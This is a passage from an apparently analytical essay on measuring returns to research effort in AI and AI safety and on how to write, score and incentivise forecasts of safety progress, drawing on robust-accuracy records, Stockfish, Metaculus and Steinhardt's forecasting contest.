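The analyst can then estimate λ and β separately with standard software. But the logarithm of zero or a negative number is undefined, so the method fails whenever progress stalls or reverses, as it did when US productivity fell between 1976 and 1983.

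Maximum likelihood estimation avoids this by adding random variation to the equation itself and finding the values of λ and β that make the observed history most probable. Erdil and colleagues applied it to Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers regularly publish its playing strength. They converted gains in strength into the equivalent savings in computation and measured effort by the number of tests the developers ran each day. Their model allowed for sudden jumps, such as the one in 2020, when the developers added a small neural network.

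Bayesian estimation is for fields with very little data. The analyst starts with a broad range of beliefs about λ and β and narrows it using whatever data exist. Erdil and colleagues did this for four kinds of software, using a single average rate of improvement for each. They measured research effort by the number of authors who published on each subject.

| Field | Naive r | Better estimate of r | 90% interval |
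|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.16 to 0.34 |
| Stockfish | 2.4 | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 |
| Computer vision | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Logic-problem solvers | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

The first two intervals are approximations based on the published standard errors, and the interval for the US economy assumes that research effort has some positive effect. For Stockfish, the naive method gave an estimate almost three times as large as the better one.

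The Bayesian intervals are too wide for most funding decisions. In linear programming, a method for finding the best way to allocate limited resources, doubling effort at every date could eventually make software anywhere from 19 per cent more efficient to more than eight times as efficient. Still, the data narrowed the range a great deal from the starting beliefs, which included any r from about 0.03 to 37.

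These intervals also depend on the equation and the data being right. For example, the rate of improvement for logic-problem solvers comes from combining a finding that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. Estimates of r also depend on whom the analyst counts. For chess programs, that could be only the developers of the leading programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software. In a young field, the narrower group often grows much faster, which makes r look smaller.

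### AI research and the role of compute

Estimates of r for AI research have become more common because r also affects how fast AI could improve itself. If AI systems did all the research, better AI would mean more research effort, and progress would speed up for as long as r stayed above 1 and nothing else held it back. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI, from work by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

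Those estimates attribute to researchers progress that may have come from compute. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill also use figures for a leading laboratory where staff grew about 2.3-fold a year, compute 3.7-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. If all the progress is attributed to researchers, r is 1.3. If compute accounts for two thirds of research input, r is about 0.95 for both inputs together and only 0.32 for researchers alone. They propose testing compute's contribution by randomising compute budgets.

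The two-thirds weight is uncertain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives mental work a weight of 70 per cent, based on labour's share of US research spending in general. If researchers were given that weight, the same growth figures would give a return to researchers alone of about 0.8, two and a half times as high.

Estimates of progress vary as well. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of how fast algorithms have reduced the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One estimate is 2.5-fold a year for the initial training of the largest models, and another is tenfold a year for the whole development process. If research effort tripled every year, r would be 0.8 using the first estimate and 2.1 using the second. The paper also reports that no data exist on how much compute companies use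 to run AI systems that do research.

All these weighted averages assume that extra researchers can partly make up for a shortage of compute. Economists measure how well one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is zero, the two inputs work only in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis, and when it is above 1, they replace each other easily. Suppose researchers and compute initially matter equally and a laboratory doubles its researchers without adding compute. Its effective research effort rises by 47 per cent if σ is 2.58 but does not rise if σ is zero.

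*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to estimate σ from the records of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If compute and researchers are good substitutes, the companies should have used much more compute per researcher as a result.

Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58 with their first model. For their second, they assumed that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest AI models, so each experiment gets more expensive as those models grow. They then estimated a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. The two results imply almost opposite advice for a laboratory deciding whether to hire safety researchers or buy chips, and Whitfill and Wu do not know which model is right.

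The existing data are poor, though better data might not settle the matter. There are only 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute that year on experiments and only 10 per cent on final training runs. Even if the two sources define research differently, ratios of one to three and nine to one are hard to reconcile.

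### A safety example: robust image classifiers

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is one of the few safety measures with public data going back several years. These are the records on RobustBench, with the corrected scores described earlier.

| Date | Record | Additional training images | Network depth and width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | None | 34 layers, width 10 |
| 2019 | 59.53% | Yes | 28 layers, width 10 |
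| October 2020 | 65.87% | Yes | 70 layers, width 16 |
| March 2021 | 66.56% | Yes | 70 layers, width 16 |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 50 million artificial | 70 layers, width 16 |
| 2024 | 73.71% | 300 million artificial | 94 layers, width 16 |

An analyst could measure effort by counting papers on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to fool such models. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini kept a list that aimed to include all of these papers. Carlini (2018), a page last updated in November 2019, says the list had more than 1,000 papers, and Waseda University's *New pages* reports a final total of 13,697 when updates stopped in September 2025. These totals are too far apart in time for year-by-year estimates, but they allow a comparison of two periods. The first period starts from a score of zero, which is what an ordinary classifier gets under these attacks.

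| Period | Papers added | Gain in the record | Gain per 1,000 papers | Gain per doubling of all papers so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2019 | About 1,000 | 59.5 points | 59.5 points | 6.0 points |
| November 2019 to September 2025 | About 12,700 | 14.2 points | 1.1 points | 3.8 points |

The gain per paper fell by a factor of about 53, or about 25 if the true total in November 2019 was 2,000. But the gain per doubling, counting from the first paper, fell by a factor of only 1.6. Most of the 53-fold fall is therefore consistent with logarithmic returns, under which the gain per paper falls as papers accumulate.

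The 2024 record was still at the top of the leaderboard in a copy stored in April 2026. Waseda University, which has continued the list with the help of a classifier trained on Carlini's entries, counted another 2,806 papers between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026.

Most of the papers were not attempts to raise this score. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) searched ten years of arXiv papers and found just over 10,000 that might concern adversarial examples, of which only 1,652 might concern defences. Papers about new attacks count as effort here, but they can only lower the corrected scores. Research topics have also shifted, and many recent entries on the Waseda list are about language models, AI agents and robots. If 30 per cent of the early papers aimed at this kind of robustness but only 10 per cent of the later ones did, the gain per relevant paper would have fallen about 18-fold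 instead of 53-fold. AI tools that make papers easier to write would also exaggerate the fall.

Growth in data and compute has the opposite effect. The 2024 record used six times as many artificial images as the 2023 record and a larger network. Without that growth, the later papers would probably have added less, so the ratio may understate the fall in what researchers achieved by themselves. There were also fewer points left to gain, especially if the ceiling is near 90 per cent, as the scaling experiments predicted.

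The falling ratio is good evidence that the early pace did not continue as the number of papers grew. It does not show that researchers became less productive, and it can't be used to estimate what a funder would get by paying another hundred people to work on the problem. That would require knowing how many people worked on it, how much compute they had, and what would have happened without them.

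### Confounders that better statistics cannot remove

When effort and progress both rise steadily, the data cannot separate λ from β. If the logarithms of effort and progress have a correlation of ρ, n observations carry about as much information about each exponent as n × (1 − ρ²) observations would if the two were uncorrelated. In the US data the correlation is 0.974, so 67 years of records carry about as much information as three years without the correlation. Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that measured research effort had no effect on US productivity (p = 0.13). A more complicated model would not help, because the history contains too few periods in which effort and progress did not move together.

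Stockfish is a better case because its testing effort varied more independently of its progress. A model that included effort fitted significantly better than one without it (p = 0.004). When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80 per cent of the data, the remaining 20 per cent was about 16 times as probable under the model with effort.

But developers may have run more tests because they had promising ideas, in which case progress led to more effort as well as resulting from it. Erdil and colleagues looked for an instrument to address this but did not find a convincing one. Whitfill and Wu used local wages as an instrument for what AI companies pay relative to the cost of compute. This addressed reverse causation, but their two models of research still gave very different results, 2.77 and 0.13, and the instrument could not show which model was correct.

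A single safety problem also has a very short history. Fitting the idea production function requires at least four measurements of progress, and more to estimate how much the results vary by chance. The six CIFAR-10 records give only five changes from which to estimate θ, λ, β and the random variation. Adding compute as a separate input would leave no spare data to check the fit.

### What a panel of safety problems would add

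A panel follows many problems over the same years. An analyst with records on 40 safety problems, such as deception, sycophancy and prompt injection, could fit

log(growth rate of A) = problem effect + year effect + λ log(researcher hours) + κ log(compute) − β log A + error

The problem effect accounts for some problems being consistently harder than others. The year effect accounts for anything that speeds up or slows down work on all of them equally, such as a new generation of AI models. The analyst then compares changes across problems. For example, if hours spent on deception grew faster than hours spent on sycophancy one year, the analyst can check whether progress on deception also sped up more. This requires more than one problem, because with only one the analyst cannot separate the effect of that year's extra effort from a good year for the whole field. Including compute separately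 would also address the main omission in the estimates for AI research.

Precision would improve too. Suppose that, after subtracting the problem and year effects, the standard deviation is 0.4 for log effort and 0.8 for the random variation in log progress. With 40 problems over five years, the margin of error on λ would be about ±0.3. With four problems, about as many as the companies in Whitfill and Wu's data, the margin would be more than ±1.1, too wide to distinguish no effect from fully proportional returns.

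Researchers would still put more effort into problems that look promising. If they move to a problem just as it becomes easier, neither the problem effect nor the year effect captures that. The panel would be much more useful if some of the changes in effort came from prizes or grants assigned by lottery, which would provide the instrument that Erdil and colleagues lacked. Progress on one problem may also help with another, which would make added effort look less effective than it is.

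Zero has no logarithm, so a log regression can't include years in which a problem saw no progress. Dropping those years would remove the failures a funder needs to know about, so the analyst should use a likelihood model instead. With only five years of data per problem, the estimate of β is also biased upwards, because the problem effect absorbs some of the luck that went into A. Subtracting averages worsens the downward bias in λ caused by errors in recorded hours.

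The records would have to start before anyone knew which problems would see progress, and include problems that were later abandoned. Every quarter, laboratories would report researcher hours, agent-hours and compute for each problem, and an outside group would run the same held-out tests on the best available methods. Recording hours would cost about $350,000 a year if 277 researchers, the 2022 headcount for technical safety work, each spent ten minutes a week on it at $150 an hour. Testing would cost extra.

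Companies already hold much of this information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems, and Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring such reports. Neither proposal includes a breakdown by safety problem. Without one, analysts could estimate the returns to AI research as a whole but would have to guess how much of the effort went into safety.

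## How to write and score forecasts of whether a safety problem will yield

Historical records only cover problems that people have worked on for years. For a newer problem, a funder can use forecasts instead. The forecasters must preregister them by putting them in a dated record before anyone knows the outcome.

### From a vague claim to a question

Nobody can score the claim "interpretability will be solved by 2029", because it doesn't define "solved". A registered tractability forecast needs six parts. The table applies them to one interpretability problem, finding a behaviour that someone deliberately planted in a model.

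| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Named problem | Identifying hidden behaviours in language models from their internal workings |
| Measure with a fixed test | Percentage of 50 planted behaviours, one per model, that the best published method identifies using 10 GPU-hours per model. The resolver fixes the models by 1 January 2027 and keeps the answers secret |
| Date | 31 December 2028 |
| Level of effort | $8 million to $12 million spent on the problem in 2027 and 2028, according to a named list of funders |
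| Probability distribution | A 10 per cent chance of a result below 12, an even chance of one below 30, and a 90 per cent chance of one below 65 |
| Resolver | A testing group that made no forecast and neither does nor funds the research |

The question also needs rules for awkward cases, such as leaked answers or a year in which nobody publishes a method. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* reports that even Metaculus, a professionally curated forecasting site, annuls about 8 per cent of its questions because of ambiguity or other problems.

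The answer format also matters a little. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020) randomly varied how they asked for forecasts, and most of the variations made little difference. But people gave higher forecasts when the slider covered a wider range, so every forecaster should see the same slider range.

### Scores and calibration

Scoring is simplest for a yes-or-no question, such as whether the best method will identify at least half of the planted behaviours. The Brier score is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Lower scores are better for both.

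| Forecast | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Logarithmic, if yes | Logarithmic, if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 4.61 |

Both rules are strictly proper, so forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 70 per cent expects a Brier score of 0.21 from saying so and 0.25 from saying 90 per cent. The rules differ mainly in the penalty for confident mistakes, which can never exceed 1 under the Brier rule but has no upper limit under the logarithmic rule. To score a whole distribution, the resolver can ask for the chance that the result will exceed 10 per cent, 20 per cent and so on up to 90, then average the nine Brier scores.

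A forecaster is well calibrated if events given a 70 per cent chance happen about 70 per cent of the time. Calibration alone does not make forecasts useful. If 30 per cent of all questions resolve as yes, someone who answers "30 per cent" every time is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.21. A second forecaster might divide the same questions into a likely third, where 70 per cent resolve as yes, and an unlikely two thirds, where 10 per cent do. Even if the second forecaster overstates the difference by forecasting 80 and 5 per cent, their Brier score is much better, at about 0.135.

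### How many questions it takes to compare two forecasters

Imagine a set of questions that each have a true probability of 60 per cent. Ana always says 60 and Ben always says 70. When the answer is yes, Ben's Brier score is better by 0.07, and when it is no, Ana's is better by 0.13. Ana's average advantage is therefore 0.6 × (−0.07) + 0.4 × 0.13, or 0.01 per question, and the standard deviation of the difference is 0.098. The number of questions needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting her advantage at the 5 per cent level is

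n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.098 / 0.01)² ≈ 750

If Ben said 80 instead of 70, about 190 questions would be enough. If he said 70 and there were 25 questions, he would get the better score 27 per cent of the time, even though he is always wrong by 10 points. Simulations in Metaculus Journal's *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* gave a similar result, with a fairly large difference in skill being statistically significant less than half the time on 100 questions.

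These figures assume that the questions are independent, but a new generation of AI models could speed up work on many safety problems at once. If the difference between two forecasters' scores had a correlation of just 0.05 between questions, 100 questions would carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. Correlated questions also encourage gambling in contests that reward only the top score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that a forecaster can bet on one big event and answer every related question as if that event were certain. This often fails badly but is more likely to finish first than honest forecasting. Organisers should therefore base payment on forecasters' average scores instead of their rank.

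### Forecasts with and without extra funding

The forecast in the first table covers only one level of effort, so it doesn't show what more effort would add. To estimate that, a funder needs forecasts for at least two levels of effort. If forecasters expect the best method to identify 30 per cent of the behaviours with $10 million of funding and 38 per cent with $20 million, the implied elasticity is ln(38/30) / ln 2, or 0.34.

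Only one of the two forecasts can resolve. If the funder spends $20 million, someone who predicted 38 per cent at both funding levels, thinking the extra money would make no difference, will get the same score as someone who predicted 30 per cent at the lower level and 38 per cent at $20 million.

The funder's choice may also depend on how promising the problem looks, in which case even honest, accurate forecasts mislead. Suppose half of all problems are promising and will reach 40 per cent, and the other half will reach 20 per cent, regardless of spending. The funder doubles its spending on 80 per cent of the promising problems and 20 per cent of the others. Results will then average 36 per cent on the problems with doubled funding and 24 per cent on the rest. Correct forecasts of both averages will imply an elasticity of 0.58, although funding has no effect.

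### Decision markets

Forecasters may also try to influence the decision. In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event, and the price serves as a forecast. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes a decision market as a set of such markets, one for each possible action, with a rule for turning the forecasts into a decision. The organiser cancels the markets for the actions not taken. If the rule always selects the action with the best forecast, traders can sometimes profit by lying.

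A funder has one grant to give to either problem A or problem B. The current market forecast is that the grant would close 40 per cent of the headroom on A or 30 per cent on B. The last trader knows the true figures are 45 and 10. Traders earn the amount by which they reduce the squared error of the forecast they change.

| The trader's forecasts | Payment if the funder picks the higher forecast | Expected payment if the funder randomises |
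|---|---|---|
| Honest: A 45, B 10 | 25 (A gets the grant) | 425 |
| False: A 5, B 10 | 400 (B gets the grant) | −1,175 |

The trader gets B funded by lowering A's forecast to 5, and collects a large payment for correcting B's forecast. A goes unfunded, so nobody tests its false forecast, and the funder closes 10 per cent of the headroom instead of 45.

The remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen and divide the payment by that chance. If B has a 5 per cent chance, for example, the organiser multiplies payments on B by 20. On average, traders then earn as much as if the funder had tested both options, so the trader would lose more by lying about A than they could gain on B. However, the funder must sometimes choose an option it expects to be worse, as *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes. Payments also become erratic, since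 the trader's correction to B would now earn 8,000 one time in twenty and nothing otherwise.

A funder with 40 problems could use a simpler version. It would collect forecasts at both funding levels for all 40, then draw ten problems at random and double the funding for a random five of those. It could use the forecasts however it liked for the other 30, but it would pay forecasters only for their accuracy on the ten. A false forecast could not affect which of the ten got extra money, so it would only lower the forecaster's expected payment. Researchers who hope to receive the grants would still have a reason to exaggerate, so the funder should exclude them from forecasting.

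The lottery also removes the bias that comes from choosing promising problems to fund, but one round would give only a rough estimate of the effect of funding. If results varied between problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, the margin of error on the difference between funded and unfunded problems would be about 19 points. Five rounds would reduce it to about 8, and adjusting for the forecasts would reduce it to about 6 if the forecasts had a correlation of 0.7 with the results.

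### How well experts predict research results

Most of the evidence on expert forecasts of research comes from the social sciences. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2016) asked 208 academics to predict how hard people would work at a simple online task under 15 incentives and other motivators. The academics first saw the results for three other treatments with different rates of pay. Their average forecast had a correlation of 0.77 with the results and was more accurate than 96 per cent of the individual forecasts. Averaging just five people's forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

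Academics with more seniority, citations or experience with the topic were not more accurate. Students and online workers were worse than the academics at predicting the size of the results but ranked the treatments just as well. A funder choosing between problems mainly needs the ranking, but estimating an elasticity requires the sizes. Forecasters of safety progress might do better if they first saw results at two or three lower levels of effort, as these academics did.

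In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed the first 100 studies on the Social Science Prediction Platform, a website that collects predictions of research results. Of these, 66 had results. The average forecast was again informative, but forecasters overestimated the effects of treatments, and more confident forecasters were less accurate. *Inaccurate forecasting of a randomized controlled trial* found similar optimism about a trial in which the treatment had no detectable effect. People who called themselves experts in the area were especially slow to accept evidence that the treatment didn't work.

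Funders can correct for optimism if they have a record of past forecasts. DellaVigna and Vivalt recommend shrinking forecasts and giving more weight to people who have been accurate before. If past forecasts averaged a gain of 8 points and actual gains averaged 5, a funder should expect the extra $10 million in the earlier example to raise the result from 30 per cent to about 35, which lowers the elasticity from 0.34 to 0.22. The funder should also check that forecasters can beat a simple rule, such as assuming that last year's gain will repeat. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists often could not beat such rules.

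Markets have also done fairly well at predicting which published findings will hold up when other researchers repeat the study. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* combines results from four projects, in which markets were right about 76 of 104 findings (73 per cent) and surveys about 68 of 103 (66 per cent). Surveys are simpler to run, and the gap is small enough that a funder could reasonably start with a survey.

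Forecasts are cheap compared with the research. If ten people each spent ten minutes on every forecast, covering 40 problems at two funding levels would take 133 hours and cost $20,000 at $150 an hour. The social scientists were predicting the results of studies with a fixed design. Forecasting what a field will achieve over two years is probably harder, because the forecaster also has to guess which methods people will invent.

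### Language models as forecasters

Experts may be worse at predicting AI research. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two ways to jailbreak a model, and asked researchers and a language model which idea had worked better. Groups of five researchers voted on 45 pairs in fields they knew and chose correctly on 22. A version of GPT-4.1 that was trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and could search older papers chose correctly on 29. On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the model was right 77 per cent of the time.

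Without that training, leading models scored close to 50 per cent, which Wen and colleagues describe as no better than guessing. That description may be too harsh, because they asked each question twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and marked the model wrong if its answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random both times would have scored only 25 per cent.

More recent models do better when they can see the results of earlier experiments. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, used 2,653 experiments on training and running AI models. Given only a description of each experiment, Claude Opus 5 predicted results with an average rank correlation of 0.51. The correlation rose to 0.77 when the model also had records of earlier experiments in the same setting. Records from other settings helped less. When the model had to choose three of 16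 experiments to run, records from the same setting narrowed the gap between its best choice and the best of the 16 by an average of 58 per cent.

These experiments were on capability and efficiency, and each prediction was about one specific change rather than the return to a larger budget. The 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues logged in their study of automated researchers would allow a similar test on safety. If such forecasts work on safety, using them would also change the response curve, because a team that skips its worst ideas makes more progress with the same compute.

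Tests of AI forecasters can easily exaggerate their skill. Researchers usually ask about events that have already happened, since waiting for new ones can take years, and Paleka and colleagues describe several ways for the answers to leak:

- The timing of the test can reveal the answer. If someone in 2027 grades the question "Will anyone break this safeguard by 2030?", the answer must be yes, because nobody could know yet that it was no. At least 10 per cent of the questions in one dataset were trivial for this reason.
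- Search engines return later information even when users restrict the dates. A search for "jan 6" limited to pages from before 2020 brought up results about US politics, an association that arose only in 2021.
- Models sometimes know about events after their official training cut-off.
- A model may have read human forecasts of the same question, so matching human accuracy may only mean that it copied them.

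Wen and colleagues' best protection against leaks was a test on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. The system got 21 right, but someone flipping a coin would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues ran all their experiments themselves, so Claude is unlikely to have seen the results before. A safety register could rule out leaks by collecting the models' forecasts before anyone runs the experiments.

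### Choosing questions and publishing forecasts

People tend to write questions about problems that already have a good test and on which researchers are making progress. Forecasts on those questions could be accurate and still mislead readers about the field as a whole. Annulling questions about abandoned problems leaves out failures, just as omitting unclaimed prizes would in a study of contests. The register should therefore start from a fixed list of problems, ask the same questions about each, and count an abandoned problem as no progress.

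Forecasts can also change what they predict. If researchers read that a problem has a 5 per cent chance of yielding, some will leave it, which may make the forecast come true. An optimistic forecast could attract people and make the problem more likely to yield. Keeping forecasts sealed until the end prevents this but makes them useless for deciding what to fund. A compromise is to publish forecasts for a random half of the problems and seal the rest. Comparing the two halves would show how much publication affects progress.

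Investigators should register their analysis as well as their predictions. The plan should name the main measure and its scale, the statistical model, and the rules for excluding data. Without a plan, an analyst who tries five independent measures has a 23 per cent chance of finding a "significant" effect on at least one, even if funding does nothing. The *Journal of Development Economics* accepts some studies based on their plans, before the results exist, and according to the Social Science Prediction Platform, it encourages those researchers to collect forecasts too.

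AI agents can follow the same practice. Chen and colleagues made each agent describe its method in a short paper before training began, then froze the text so the agent could not invent a new rationale after seeing the score. Freezing the text doesn't correct for picking the best of 150 attempts, so a register also needs to record every attempt.

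## What scored forecasts have shown so far

Few forecasts about AI safety have reached their resolution dates, and most of those were written to track AI in general. The closest thing to a scored forecast of tractability is one question in a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned in 2021.

### Steinhardt's contest

*Updates and Lessons from AI Forecasting* (2021), Steinhardt's Bounded Regret post presenting the contest, describes six questions, two on geopolitics and four on future AI capabilities. The post counts robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 as one of the four capabilities. The other three are competition mathematics (the MATH benchmark), general knowledge (MMLU) and recognising actions in short videos (Something Something v2). For each benchmark, forecasters predicted the best score anyone would have reached by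 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025.

The forecasters came from Hypermind, a site that pays people for accurate predictions. Between 60 and 70 people forecast each benchmark, for a prize pool of $5,000 that covered all four years, or about $20 per person per question.

| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
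| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the range the forecasters considered 90 per cent likely. Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, which may have made some ranges too narrow. Low pay may also have discouraged careful work, but it can't fully explain the misses. Steinhardt paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 for a separate MATH forecast, and the group gave only about a one-in-four chance of a score above 50.3 per cent by 2026.

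Robust accuracy was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. The forecasters expected a gain of 3.8 points, but the record stayed at 66.6 per cent, where it had been since March 2021, so a forecast of no change would have been exactly right.

The outcome depended on whether results from weak tests counted. The published result of 66.6 per cent matches the record after corrections for stronger attacks. The neural ODE model had reached 71.28 per cent under the standard attacks alone, and by that figure the forecasters would have been slightly too pessimistic.

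### The later dates

Steinhardt's 2023 follow-up scored only MATH and MMLU, but the leaderboard provides the outcomes for robustness. In Carlini's published copy of the leaderboard, the best entries from 2023 reached 70.69 per cent and, after June, 71.07 per cent. The record rose to 73.71 per cent in 2024 and had not changed by June 2025. The table compares these outcomes with two simple rules, one assuming no change from 2021 and the other assuming that the 3.8-point gain expected in the first year would be repeated every year.

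| 30 June | Record | No change | 3.8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 66.6% | 66.6% | 70.4% |
| 2023 | 70.7% | 66.6% | 74.2% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 66.6% | 78.0% |
| 2025 | 73.7% | 66.6% | 81.8% |

The record passed the level forecast for June 2022 in 2023, between six and eighteen months late. By 2025 the no-change rule was 7 points too low and the other rule was 8 points too high. A rule that predicted half the expected gain each year would have been within 2 points on all four dates, though that rule is easy to pick in hindsight. Robustness therefore looked harder to improve after the first year than it turned out to be, even though progress was still slow. Bartoldson and colleagues, who set the 2024 record, point out that the best models classify almost every unaltered image correctly.

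### Why the contest says little about effort

The contest did not record how much effort went into each problem. Robust accuracy may have stalled in 2021 and 2022 because a lot of work achieved little, or because few teams seriously tried to improve it. The MATH result came from one large project, Google's Minerva, which trained a language model on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical material. In 2023, researchers raised the robustness record by 4 points by training image classifiers on 50 million artificial images. An analyst would need to know the staff and compute behind both projects before concluding that one problem responds less to effort than the other.

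Forecasters can also misjudge how much effort a problem will attract, even if they are right about the returns to that effort. Eli Lifland came 70th of 146 forecasters in the contest's 2022 round. In *Personal forecasting retrospective*, Lifland attributes part of the miss on MATH and MMLU to underestimating how many easy improvements people would find once GPT-3 had attracted interest in language models. That is largely a mistake about how many people would work on the problem. A forecast conditional on effort would have separated it from a mistake about how hard the problem was.

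The resolution date also matters, because records move in jumps. Google released the 50.3 per cent score on MATH on the day the question resolved. The previous record was about 7 per cent, so if the question had closed a day earlier, the forecast of 12.7 per cent would have been too high, as the robustness forecast was.

The comparison between benchmarks also depends on the scale used to measure progress. If the ceiling for robust accuracy is about 90 per cent, as Bartoldson's scaling experiments suggest, the forecasters expected researchers to close 16 per cent of the remaining gap in the first year, compared with 6 per cent on MATH. By this measure they were more optimistic about robustness than about mathematics, which may explain some of the difference in their errors.

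### Counts of safety papers

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, commissioned a larger set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed the 69 of the tournament's 111 questions that had resolved by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated both computing power and the number of papers. About 70 per cent of the forecasts did better than treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely, but on average the tournament's forecasts scored worse than other numerical forecasts on Metaculus.

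Safety was not one of the tournament's four categories, though some of the questions about papers covered it. Metaculus asked *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* about a six-month period. It also asked the question about a full year and, a month after that, about two years.

| Period | Forecast | Result | Forecast too high by |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 to June 2021 | 287 | 260 | 10% |
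| January 2021 to January 2022 | 583 | 560 | 4% |
| February 2021 to February 2023 | 1,464 | 1,211 | 21% |

All three forecasts were slightly too high. For the two longer periods, the result fell within the range that forecasters gave a 50% chance of containing it. The periods overlap, so a slow spring in 2021 would have lowered all three counts. Seasonal timing may explain some of the errors. Prieto notes that paper counts over six months may depend on conference deadlines, and Lifland admits to ignoring seasonal patterns in at least one round.

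These questions measure effort or output, not how much safer AI became. They still help interpret other forecasts, because a forecaster who expects too much work on a problem will usually expect too much progress. If the elasticity is one half, overestimating effort by 21 per cent makes predicted progress about 10 per cent too high, even if the forecaster understands the problem perfectly.

Two longer-range Metaculus questions are still open. The first is due to resolve on 31 December 2026, and forecasters expected 7,121 safety papers from 2021 through 2026. Reaching that number would take about 1,500 papers a year after early 2023, roughly two and a half times the earlier rate. As with other recent paper counts, AI writing tools could account for much of that increase. They could also inflate the count for the second question, which has an estimate of 14,500 papers by February 2031.

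The site also lists results for 2026 on two questions with the short titles "Fields Medalists Trying AI Safety", which resolved no, and "Leading Lab No Safety", which resolved yes. These questions are about who works on safety and how companies treat it, so neither measures progress on a technical problem.

### Danger levels as a substitute for safety

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey by AI Digest, in which 421 people made forecasts for the end of 2025. Four questions used the risk levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models.

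| Risk | Change in level | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None |

The three resolved forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50 per cent every time. With so few questions, one surprise determines the result. Here the surprise was in biology, where many respondents doubted that models would meaningfully help non-experts make biological weapons.

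A higher risk level means that a model could do more damage if its safeguards failed, but it doesn't measure whether the safeguards improved. A company could make great progress on safety in the same year that all its models moved up a level, so these results don't show that safety got worse.

The results also depended on the risk levels OpenAI set for its own models, and some forecasters expected it to avoid reporting increases. The persuasion question has no result because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. A forecast that depends on one developer's risk framework can become impossible to score if the developer revises the framework.

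### Expert tournaments and panels

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 people in 2022, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", people with strong records of forecasting general questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's analysis, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved. Its AI results are about capability. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent.

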